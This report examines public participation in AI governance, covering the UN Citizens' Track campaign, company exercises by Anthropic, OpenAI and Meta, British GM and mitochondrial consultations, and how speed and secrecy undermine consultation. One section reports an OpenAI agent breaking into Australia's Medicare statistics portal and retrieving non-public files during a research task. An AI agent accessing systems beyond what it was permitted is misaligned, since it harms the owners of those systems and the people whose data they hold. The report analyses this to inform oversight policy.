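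In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and stakeholders that could host such a panel. A coalition of about 30 organisations, including Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute, then began campaigning for a "Citizens' Track" within it. Under the proposal, communities around the world would hold their own assemblies on AI, and the Dialogue would create "docking points" for the results, such as a chance to contribute to the agenda beforehand and a slot in the main programme. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, which summarises the campaign's white paper, asks leaders to commit to these docking points and funders to pay for the assemblies.

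In its submission before the first Dialogue, the coalition made some requests that would have been easy to grant. It wanted exhibition space for the results of earlier panels, speaking time for their representatives, and live video links so that panel members elsewhere could question the experts in Geneva. It also asked the Dialogue to identify questions for local assemblies to discuss before the 2027 meeting. In the longer run, it wanted a standing track to report how the public's contributions had shaped the discussions, and affected communities to help check whether governments kept their commitments. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026) records the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument that building this in at the start would be easier than fixing it later.

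The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 countries. The campaign launched its proposals at a Geneva university on the second day, ran a stand at the AI for Good exhibition across town, and held a workshop in the UN's own building on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), workshop participants were still looking for ways to connect their work to the next Dialogue, so the first evidently hadn't provided any.

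The official outcome offers the campaign little. The abstract of the co-chairs' summary, in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of convergence: AI's promise and wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. It calls for "multistakeholder engagement" but doesn't mention citizens' deliberation. The United Nations' page about the next meeting, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, names governments, the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community as participants. Someone who belongs to none of these groups is in the same position as the nurse in the EU process.

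Even organised groups struggled to be heard. Five civil society coalitions complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) of few opportunities to engage directly with governments and too little representation of women and Indigenous Peoples. In the same week, the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. None of the members came from civil society or academia, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026).

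The campaign wants hundreds of community assemblies to feed into the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In September 2026 it held workshops to design a toolkit for them. At the end of July, Connected by Data (2026) acknowledged that the next steps had no dedicated budget. Climate campaigners had more official support at the equivalent stage. According to *People in the Lead*, Global Citizens' Assembly's announcement of an event at the COP30 climate summit in 2025, Brazil's presidency was to launch a permanent citizens' assembly there and invite it to report back to the next summit.

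The plan also has two weaknesses that more money wouldn't fix. The first is that communities would organise their own assemblies. This is a good way to reach people who never answer an online form, but without a lottery, the groups most eager to hold a meeting would be over-represented, and a summary of several hundred such meetings could look more representative than it was. The second is that the Dialogue is meant for exchanging practices and encouraging common approaches. Even if the campaign got every docking point it wants, citizens would have a formal hearing before a body that can't stop a model's release or oblige a government to pass a law.

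### Anthropic's public constitution

Developers can change their models, and in 2023 Anthropic tried letting the public write some of a model's rules. It ran the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways for groups to make decisions about technology.

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model compares possible answers against a principle, such as one that favours the less harmful reply, and is then adjusted to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Anthropic's employees wrote the original list. For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults, who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, voted on short statements about how an AI system should behave. They used an online platform called Polis, where they could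 also add statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, kept the statements with broad support across different groups of voters, and rewrote them in the form the training required. By Anthropic's estimate, the resulting public constitution overlapped with the company's own by about half. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

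This is the clearest case so far of public input measurably changing a model, and it is unusual. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) surveyed 131 AI projects with documented public participation and found that people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in developing or training the model. Most of those projects came from public, civic and humanitarian settings, so the survey is weak evidence about frontier developers.

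The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. The company had not promised to use the public constitution, and it kept its own. In March 2024 it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic alone chose this principle, which is the only confirmed addition to come from a thousand people's work. Its own staff wrote the far longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

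The participants also voted separately, heard no specialists and never discussed the statements with one another, so they were not a citizens' panel. The Odyssean Institute, a research group that promotes its own method of public deliberation, cites contributions such as "AI should be more convenient" as a sign that people didn't know what they were being asked to do. It fairly blames the organisers for this. A few vague entries among more than a thousand don't show that the final list was bad, but the method costs little partly because it skips the briefing.

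### OpenAI, from grants to the Model Spec

OpenAI began in May 2023 by announcing Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme of $100,000 grants for ten outside teams to test ways of gathering public views on the rules AI systems should follow. One team asked about 500 Americans which values ChatGPT should draw on when, for example, a user wants advice about an abortion. Others tried video discussions or ways of making AI-written summaries of opinion more accurate.

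OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that these experiments were not, for the time being, meant to bind its decisions, which put the programme at the lower levels of any scale of involvement. When the teams reported in January 2024, OpenAI announced a new internal team to build on their work. The grants produced methods and software, but OpenAI did not identify any ChatGPT rule that had changed because of them.

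The follow-up in August 2025 went further. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from a range of countries to rank several possible replies to prompts on which people's values differ, and to explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with those implied by the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. Where the rankings differed, OpenAI drafted possible amendments to the Model Spec. It adopted some, put off others and rejected a few, and it published its reasoning and the data.

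This is close to a reasoned reply, and better than the one Canada's respondents received about the country's AI strategy. A participant could find the amendment that matched her view and see what OpenAI had done with it. OpenAI did what an organiser promises at the Consult level of the IAP2 Spectrum. But it had not committed in advance to adopting anything, and it chose the prompts. Participants could say how a model should discuss a disputed political question, but OpenAI didn't ask them whether the model was ready for release.

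### Meta's community forums

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used a method closer to a citizens' panel. Its community forums follow the deliberative poll model, which researchers at Stanford University developed. A random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, puts questions to experts and then answers the survey again. A comparison group answers both surveys without joining the discussions, so the researchers can estimate how much the discussions changed people's minds.

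The first large forum, in late 2022, was on bullying in virtual reality and involved more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. In October 2023 Meta held one on generative AI with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted that a chatbot could use a person's past conversations to improve its answers, as long as the person knew. A later forum, in other countries, was on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

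A deliberative poll produces percentages, which company staff then have to turn into product rules. If 70% of participants accept a chatbot that remembers conversations as long as users know about it, Meta could satisfy that condition with a clear warning on the first screen or a sentence deep in its terms of service. Meta says the forums inform its work, but it hasn't set out, rule by rule, what it changed as a result. It also didn't commit in advance to following the results, which is why the forums are at the lowest level of actual influence on the Democracy Levels scale. For people outside Meta, the surveys themselves may be the most useful product, because they show what several thousand people thought after learning something about the subject.

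### What AI companies do the rest of the time

These three companies chose to publicise their exercises. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* examines less publicised projects. For this study, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, UN bodies and Amnesty International, to find out why they recommend involving stakeholders in AI development. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions concerned one specific system the respondent had worked on, which made it harder to describe good intentions instead of actual practice.

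In their guidance, 26 of the 29 organisations recommended involvement as a way to rebalance power over decisions, for example by giving affected communities a voice in a system's purpose. Among the practitioners, 11% cited giving affected people agency as a reason for involving anyone, while 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted to make the product more usable.

This shaped whom they involved. End users took part in 58% of cases and the general public in 4%, although 28% of respondents said their system affected the public. Affected people who didn't use the system took part in 11% of cases, although 32% of respondents said their system affected such people. Kallina and colleagues found that teams were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it.

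Timing also limited people's influence. Companies mostly brought outsiders in to try a prototype or test its usability, after the main decisions had been made. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or the people it affected. Nearly all described their own managers or a customer's setting the objective. Eight saw potential conflicts between their employer's commercial interests and what stakeholders might say, and one reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

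Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants worked on many kinds of AI in many industries, so the percentages don't describe OpenAI or Anthropic. The interviewees volunteered to talk about stakeholder involvement, so they probably care about it more than their colleagues do, but even they had seen little involvement of the kind the guidance recommends.

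The study also helps explain the developers' public exercises. It suits a company to ask how its chatbot should answer, since the replies may improve the product and are unlikely to stop it. Asking whether to release a model in March could cost the company a lot of money if people said no.

### Practice for later, or a substitute for power?

The Odyssean Institute makes this complaint most bluntly, saying OpenAI's grants looked like "market research masquerading as a public good" because participants only advised and the experiments weren't connected to release decisions. It makes a similar point about Anthropic's public constitution, which affected one part of the training and left everything else about the model unchanged. The Institute argues that public involvement is only symbolic unless it comes with enforceable authority.

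Some of this is overstated. The institute claims that OpenAI asked how AI could improve democracy rather than how to develop AI democratically, but the institute also describes the grants as a way of finding out how powerful models should behave. It would like organisations to adopt its own process instead, which gives it a reason to be harsh. A chatbot's behaviour is also a serious subject. When hundreds of millions of people use the same system, how it talks about an election or responds to a suicidal teenager is a public matter, and people outside the company ought to have a view on it.

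The companies' best reply is that nobody should hand over a dangerous decision to an untested process. Before 2023 there was no established way to turn a thousand people's opinions into training data, or to check whether the resulting model behaved differently, but now there is. Ovadya and colleagues, who designed the Democracy Levels, likewise warn developers against binding themselves too quickly. On this view, the early exercises were practice, so it makes little sense to criticise them for having no consequences.

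That was a good answer in 2023, but it gets weaker each year that the stakes of the exercises stay the same. A company that was practising for something would presumably say what, and by when. For example, it could name a type of decision it intended to share and the standard a process would have to meet first. OpenAI made no such commitment with its grants or its 2025 survey, and neither did Anthropic or Meta with their exercises. The companies are also practising the wrong task. A developer learns very little from votes on one-line statements about how a chatbot should behave that would help it brief 60 people on a model's ability to attack a hospital's computers, or decide what to do if they ask for a delay.

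The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, argues that democratising AI through more participation takes a lot of resources and is the wrong kind of response. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already govern. He has a point about release decisions, since a regulator with legal powers could bind a developer, while a panel can only advise it. Panels could still be useful, because the regulator would need to know how much risk people accept.

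## Where do the conditions fail because the subject is technical and fast-moving?

A regulator has to explain a risk to people before it can find out how much of it they will accept. The risks of frontier AI are hard to explain, which makes three of the seven conditions for a worthwhile consultation harder to meet: that people get information they can understand, that they have enough time, and that the decision is still open. British governments faced the same difficulties years before ChatGPT, when they consulted the public on genetically modified crops and on a fertility treatment that uses DNA from three people.

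### GM Nation

By 2003 genetically modified (GM) crops were highly controversial in Britain. Protesters had tried to destroy trial fields, and scientists had argued in public about the safety of GM potatoes. The government held a public debate called GM Nation? from 3 June to 18 July 2003, on the advice of a commission it had set up. Separate reviews of the science and the economics ran alongside it. Hagan's *UK extends GM crops debate deadline* reports that the government had doubled the debate's budget to £500,000 after eleven of the scientific advisers helping to set it up attacked the government's commitment to it.

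The official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), describe how it worked in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. The organisers first held nine workshops, eight of them with people who had not been active on the issue, to learn which questions the public would ask. About 650 open meetings then drew an estimated 20,000 people, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. Separately, 77 people recruited to reflect the population joined ten closed groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings its members researched the subject on their own and kept diaries.

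Participants in the open debate and the closed groups gave different answers. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, a free online course, reports that just over half of those in the open debate wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. The closed groups didn't want early commercial growing either, but they preferred delay to giving up the technology. After the debate, pollsters interviewed a national sample of 1,363 people. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, yet 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. Rowe and colleagues concluded that the debate's participants were more negative about GM food than the public as a whole.

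In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that there was no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops. She agreed in principle to the commercial growing of one kind of GM maize, subject to two conditions (FoodNavigator, *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle*, 2004). Two months later the minister Elliot Morley insisted that the public's response had shaped the government's and that the debate was never a referendum (Hansard, 2004). The narrow approval gives his first claim some support, but Rowe and colleagues found no clear link between the debate's results and the policy.

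### Mitochondrial donation

A later exercise had a much clearer effect. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and have a little DNA of their own. Mothers pass this DNA on to their children, and faults in it can cause serious disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all of a person's genes, from the mother's egg or embryo into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. In 2012 this treatment was illegal in Britain, and ministers asked the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to find out what the public thought.

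The HFEA used five methods at once. *Evaluation of the project* (Watermeyer and Rowe, 2013) gives the numbers, and *Public dialogue* (Humphris-Bach, 2015) summarises the results.

| Method | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops in three cities, two Saturdays each | About 30 people per city, recruited to reflect the population | In favour |
| Face-to-face survey | 979 people, chosen by quota | Over half positive |
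| Open meetings in London and Manchester | 92 people | General support, very strong at one meeting |
| Patient group | 7 people affected by the disease | Families should have the choice |
| Open online questionnaire | 1,836 responses | Slightly more against than for |

In March 2013 the HFEA reported "broad public support" for mitochondrial replacement, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *HFEA announces advice to Government on mitochondrial replacement techniques*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?*, written by a campaign group, disputed this. It reported that of 1,235 answers to the questionnaire's first question, 502 called the techniques unacceptable, 349 accepted both and 106 agreed with caveats. It called this a majority against, but 502 is only 41% of 1,235. Including the 503 responses sent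 in other forms, of which it counted roughly 300 as opposed, raises the figure to 46%. Opponents did outnumber supporters on the questionnaire, as the official summary also says.

Watermeyer and Rowe attribute the conflicting results to method. Workshop members could ask questions and argue, whereas people filling in a form tended to give quicker, more instinctive answers. That is probably part of the explanation, but the survey is evidence against it being the main one, because over half of its respondents were positive without attending a workshop. Who answered seems to have mattered at least as much as what they had learned, since the online form attracted people with firm moral objections to manipulating embryos.

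The government then consulted on draft regulations. Its outcome page, *Serious mitochondrial disease*, reports 1,857 responses, four in five of which only gave a view for or against the principle. Parliament passed the regulations on 24 February 2015, two years and seven months after the first workshop.

### Can lay people judge technical questions?

Both exercises suggest that people can learn enough to discuss a technical subject sensibly. The HFEA's first workshops taught the biology with posters, a quiz, an animated video and a scientist who answered questions, and the second workshops dealt with the ethics. When Watermeyer and Rowe asked participants what was best about the workshops, the most common answer was that they had learned something.

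Members of the GM groups also changed their minds over the two weeks. They became more convinced of the possible medical benefits and more worried about the risks, especially the long-term effects on health. The Open University notes that other researchers have found the same pattern. It contradicts the old assumption that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, so a developer that pays for public education to win support may not get it.

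This evidence is limited because the GM groups had only 77 members and no comparable group answered the questions twice without taking part, so news coverage that summer could explain some of the change. Meta's forums on AI did use such a comparison group. Self-reported learning is also weaker evidence than passing a test, and a changed opinion isn't necessarily a better one. Still, both cases support the view that newcomers took the work seriously and could weigh benefits against risks they had not heard of two weeks earlier.

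They needed good information to do so, and even the HFEA did not always provide it. In the second round of workshops, a video of experts seemed to contradict what participants had learned in the first, and no scientist was present to resolve the contradiction. Six people complained in writing. That dispute concerned a single point about one well-defined technique. A panel on frontier AI would meet such disputes in nearly every session, because specialists disagree about how large the risks are and even about how to measure them.

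General teaching about AI won't fill this gap. In *AI Literacy*, Lund and Teel (2026) examine four teaching frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They argue that all four train people to use AI carefully but do little to prepare them to take part in governing it. Four frameworks are a small sample, and Lund and Teel didn't test any students. Still, someone who can write a good prompt doesn't necessarily know what to ask a safety tester, so organisers have to brief participants from scratch.

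### Who writes the question, and who does the briefing?

An organiser can give people accurate information and still steer them. In September 2022, organisers asked a citizens' jury in Cambridgeshire whether there were any circumstances in which the British government should consider legalising the intentional editing of human embryos' genes for serious genetic conditions. A juror could answer no only by ruling out every circumstance, and a yes committed the government only to considering a change. All the jurors concluded that the government should consider debating a change, though the Wellcome Genome Campus' *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) notes that their views otherwise varied a good deal. The 21 jurors were all patients or relatives of people with genetic conditions. This was a good way to hear from those most affected, but their unanimous vote is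 weak evidence of whether the wider public wants the law changed.

Suppose a ministry asks a panel, "Under what conditions should developers release models that can find security flaws in hospital software?" This wording presupposes that developers should release them. The panel could more easily say no if the ministry asked, "Should anyone release such models, and if so, when?" Officials may choose the first wording without meaning to manipulate the panel, because it matches the decision they expect to face.

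The choice of experts has a similar effect. For mitochondrial donation, an oversight group with different views checked the materials, and it could draw on scientists, ethicists and patients outside the clinics that wanted to offer the treatment. Such a group is harder to assemble for frontier AI because the people who know a model best work for its developer, and outside testers often depend on that developer for access. Some members of Canada's task force and some consultants who helped with the EU code also had ties to AI companies.

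Even an honest expert with such ties can sway a panel. An engineer who has spent three years building a model is likely to describe a delay as a loss and the release as the normal course of events, and a panel that hears four such engineers will probably start to describe them the same way. The panel still needs to hear from developers, because only they have some of the facts. But it also needs briefings from independent critics, and its members need to know who pays each speaker, including the critics.

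### Ten months of consultation, six to twelve months of catching up

Good briefing takes time, and the technology changes in the meantime. One simple measure of its pace is how long other developers take to match the leaders. In November 2026, Anthropic estimated that this often took American rivals only a few months and Chinese rivals roughly six to twelve months, according to Mathur.

The table compares that estimate with the timings for a citizens' panel on whether a new ability to break into computer systems should be available only to vetted security teams. The timings follow the OECD's guidelines, counting "several months" as three, and add two months for the government to reply, which is about how long Barcelona needed.

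| Month | The panel | The capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The government decides to hold a panel | One American developer has it |
| 3 | Officials and stakeholders have agreed the plan, and recruitment starts | Other American developers may have it |
| 5 | Members begin learning | |
| 6 | Members are halfway through or less | Chinese developers may have it, on the shorter estimate |
| 8 | The panel reports | |
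| 10 | The government replies and decides | |
| 12 | | Chinese developers have it, on the longer estimate |

By month ten, a rule that made sense for one company may have to cover several, some of them outside the government's reach. The panel would then have carefully answered an outdated question. The estimate of the gap comes from a developer that competes with the companies it describes, and a gap measured across models may not hold for a particular skill. But even if the true gap were 18 months, more than half of it would have passed before the decision came. Ten months is not slow for a government. Canada took eight months to get from its open call to its AI strategy, and the mitochondrial decision took two and a half to five times as long as Chinese developers are estimated to need to close the gap.

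Faster consultation creates other problems. Rowe and colleagues found that GM Nation gave people too little time, with six weeks for its main events. The EU's 14-day comment period mainly suited organisations with staff to spare. Participants in a rushed exercise may also suspect that the decision is already made. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), the GM debate's own report recorded that some people expected "the debate was only a camouflage".

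In the British precedents, the public could take its time because nothing irreversible happened while it deliberated. Mitochondrial donation was illegal until Parliament acted, and when Beckett spoke in 2004, no GM crop had all the approvals it needed for commercial cultivation in Britain, as Hansard (2004) records. Developers of frontier AI, however, can generally release a model unless somebody stops them, so they may settle the matter themselves during the consultation. A government could keep the decision open by banning release until it had responded to the consultation, but this would also hold back useful models, including those that help hospitals find and repair their own security flaws.

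### Which questions last?

Some questions become outdated much faster than others during a ten-month wait. Suppose a regulator asks a panel whether to restrict any model that succeeds in 60 of 100 simulated break-ins. Within a year, cheap models might all pass that threshold, or defenders might have fixed the flaws the test relies on. The threshold would then be useless, even if the panel had understood it well.

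The answer to a question about who should bear the risk doesn't depend on this year's test scores. For example, when a new model puts hospitals in danger, should the developer wait until the hospitals have secured their systems, should taxpayers fund the repairs, or should patients live with the danger for a while in return for the model's benefits? The public's answer could still change, for instance after a serious attack, but it should outlast several generations of models. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries also goes out of date more slowly than a test score, because it measures harm to people.

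One option is for the public to settle the lasting questions and leave the technical ones to experts. This would save time, and some people would welcome it. Several participants in the mitochondrial workshops thought that experts should perhaps decide such matters.

Technical choices contain value judgements. Rowe and colleagues argue that when the science is uncertain, decisions may rest largely on the experts' own values, which are no more valid than anyone else's. For example, a safety test might let through one dangerous model in ten and wrongly hold back one safe model in 20, while a stricter version would let through one dangerous model in 50 but hold back one safe model in four. Engineers can measure all four rates, but the choice of test also depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a useful one, which their training doesn't equip them to decide.

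GM Nation shows the problem with separating scientific questions from public debate too neatly. The government ran the science review, the economic review and the public debate in parallel, and the Open University reports that critics found the split especially unhelpful. Beckett's conclusion that there was no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops sounds like a finding of fact, but using it as a reason to go ahead assumes that opponents have to prove harm. The debate's report had asked for further trials, firm regulation and demonstrated benefits to society before GM crops went ahead. The science review could not resolve this disagreement about who carries the burden of proof.

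The claim is right about which answers will last, but it understates the public's role. A panel shouldn't set the pass mark for a test that may be obsolete before the panel reports. It can say which mistake it fears more, and by roughly how much, and the experts can apply that judgement each time they replace the test. The experts would also have to show in plain language what each new version lets through and holds back. Otherwise they could change the balance between the two mistakes while appearing to update only the technical details.

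## Where do the conditions fail because information is commercially sensitive or secret?

Experts can show the public what a safety test misses only if they are free to publish the results. Often they aren't, because a developer treats the results as its property or a government thinks publishing them would help an attacker. In those cases, even a panel with months to learn and a fair question would lack facts it needed.

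### Four kinds of withheld information

Developers and governments withhold four main kinds of information about frontier AI, and each kind of secrecy undermines different conditions for a worthwhile consultation.

| Information | Who may see it | Main rules | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets: training methods, data and computing power | The developer, and regulators with a legal right to it | Trade secret law; Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Sufficient information |
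| Unreleased models and launch plans | The developer, its partners and the testers it chooses | Mostly contracts and voluntary agreements | An open decision; enough time |
| Security-sensitive test results, such as those on cyberattacks or biological weapons | The developer, its outside testers and some officials | Contracts; Article 78; laws on classified information | Sufficient information; a reasoned reply |
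| Incident reports | The developer, then whoever it tells or has to tell | State law in California; no specific duty in Australia in 2026 | Sufficient information; reaching those affected |

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). It makes an exception where EU law permits disclosure, such as to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's preamble, adds national security interests and classified information to what they must protect. *Article 78* also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A foreign official could therefore read documents withheld from Europeans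 taking part in a consultation.

The public often doesn't need trade secrets to answer a consultation question. Someone deciding how much risk of a cyberattack to accept, for example, doesn't need the source code. Secrecy matters more when the question is about the secret itself. A songwriter can't say much about how a developer used her work if she doesn't know whether the developer used it.

Secrecy about launches does more damage, because developers have usually decided to release a model by the time people hear of it. Developers run some models only internally, but these can still affect outsiders.

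Security-sensitive results also limit what a government can say afterwards. Suppose a regulator blocks a model because it helped testers make a virus spread more easily. The regulator can publish its conclusion but can't describe the experiment behind it, so its reasoned reply has to leave out the main evidence.

Incident reports are the records people most need to judge whether current safeguards work. Under California's law, these reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests. The office has to publish an anonymised summary only once a year, starting in 2027.

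### An AI agent in Australia's Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The public found out 97 days later. The table lists the stages of the case in Australian time, with a question the public could usefully have answered at each one.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | A question for the public |
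|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public files | Apparently nobody | Should developers let agents use the open internet during tests? |
| 12 August | OpenAI had documented the breach by this date | OpenAI | How soon must a developer report a break-in, and to whom? |
| 10 to 23 September | OpenAI emailed the agency, which confirmed the flaw and closed the portal | OpenAI, officials and, later, ministers | The same question, with a brief notice that such a case had occurred |
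| 24 September | The prime minister announced the breach | The public, in outline | Was the delay acceptable, and what deadline should the law set? |
| 6 October | OpenAI gave evidence to a parliamentary committee | The public, in more detail | May a developer wait until it understands what happened? |
| 10 November | The government published 18 recommendations and plans for a regulator | The public, except for the full review | What must the government itself publish about the next incident? |

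OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicine, and the agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of official emails and texts, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

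OpenAI found the breach during a review of past agent activity, then waited about four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. During that time, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders about working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. OpenAI then emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

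The notice *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), invited responses to a public consultation on AI rules from 18 September to 9 October. Most of the questions in the accompanying paper, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), concerned data centres. Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026) explains that the government also asked what information AI developers should have to give it and whether they should disclose "reportable AI incidents".

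On the day the consultation opened, a Services Australia official texted a colleague in the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". A briefing for the minister that afternoon described the breach as low impact and without regulatory implications, although another part of the government was asking the public how to regulate such incidents. The prime minister's office learned of the breach only the next day, so the people who wrote the consultation paper probably didn't know about it. Respondents were left without the most relevant Australian example, although nobody intended to mislead them.

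Knowing about the Medicare breach could have changed the answers of people who responded in the first six days. As Mondaq describes the proposal, developers authorised to train large models in Australia would have to disclose incidents. This duty might have missed an agent that a company trained and ran abroad. Anyone who knew about the breach could have spotted this gap, but the early respondents had no chance to. The government's November plan covers every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and the breach is a likelier reason for this wider scope than the consultation.

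The government had some reason to wait before going public, because it had to confirm the flaw, close the portal and check other systems. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that officials didn't clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, two days before the announcement. But officials could have told respondents that an AI agent had entered a government system and that details would follow. The portal had been offline since 15 September, so such a short notice would hardly have helped an attacker.

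OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the October hearing. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to report even partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* records that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says OpenAI had been trying to devise its own standard for voluntary disclosure and should probably have talked to more people about it. The public has a legitimate view on how quickly people should be told that a machine has broken into their health system's website, but until the hearing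 OpenAI had decided this alone.

Three days before the consultation closed, the hearing gave Australians the fullest account so far. A small charity that had already responded would have had little time to write a second response.

### Who has the power to decide?

Even with full information, Australians would have had no control over OpenAI's model. Their government could close its own portal and propose laws, but Albanese's immediate options with OpenAI were to complain to Altman and seek advice on whether the company had committed an offence. An organiser that can't change a decision fails another of the seven conditions, however much it can disclose.

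Release decisions show the same problem. In late September OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, as Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports. OpenAI made that choice alone, though holding the model back may well have been wise. The Australian plans would only partly change this. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties, including independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, but none requires a developer to get permission before a release.

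The main American agreement of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also leaves the companies in charge. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring controls, bring in an external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work.

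According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common auditor or set a single testing method. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers as described includes a public report. Outsiders might therefore learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

The wording is weak too. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, points out that the companies say only that they "believe" they "should" adopt the controls. Their one firm promise is to meet regularly to set standards. By contrast, the security agreements CFIUS makes with companies must by law be verifiable and enforceable. Binding promises would be an improvement, but CFIUS also negotiates in confidence, so copying its method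 would not give the public any say in them.

There is no sign that anyone sought public comment on the accord. Press accounts describe a meeting between the president and technology executives and don't mention a consultation. The law probably didn't require one, since the federal duty to take comments applies to agency rules, not voluntary agreements. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus, reads the text as an agreement "not to give the public a voice", though the text doesn't address the subject.

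The signatories say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. If an agency did so through regulation, it would normally have to invite public comments. But by then the companies might have spent years agreeing standards among themselves, and officials would be reluctant to start again, so the public would be commenting on a proposal that was no longer at a formative stage.

### How much of the secrecy is justified?

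Some information about advanced AI is clearly sensitive. A company that spends billions working out how to train a model will spend less if rivals can read the method for free, and a foreign government could use the method too. Publishing a security flaw before it is fixed makes it easier to exploit. Companies may also report more mistakes if they don't expect to see each one in the news. After the Medicare breach, the Australian review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses, according to Piper Alderman. A regulator could learn more from a hundred confidential reports than from ten public ones.

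These reasons cover less than companies and governments tend to claim. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that under Article 78 a company can often block access just by asserting that something is confidential, whereas regulators face a demanding test. It overstates the legal problem by treating "strictly necessary" as the standard for disclosing information, when in Article 78 the phrase limits which data authorities may request from companies. Its practical worry is still plausible, because outsiders can't easily challenge a claim about a document they haven't seen. Nobody knows how often such claims are exaggerated, because someone with access to the documents would have to check a sample of them to find out.

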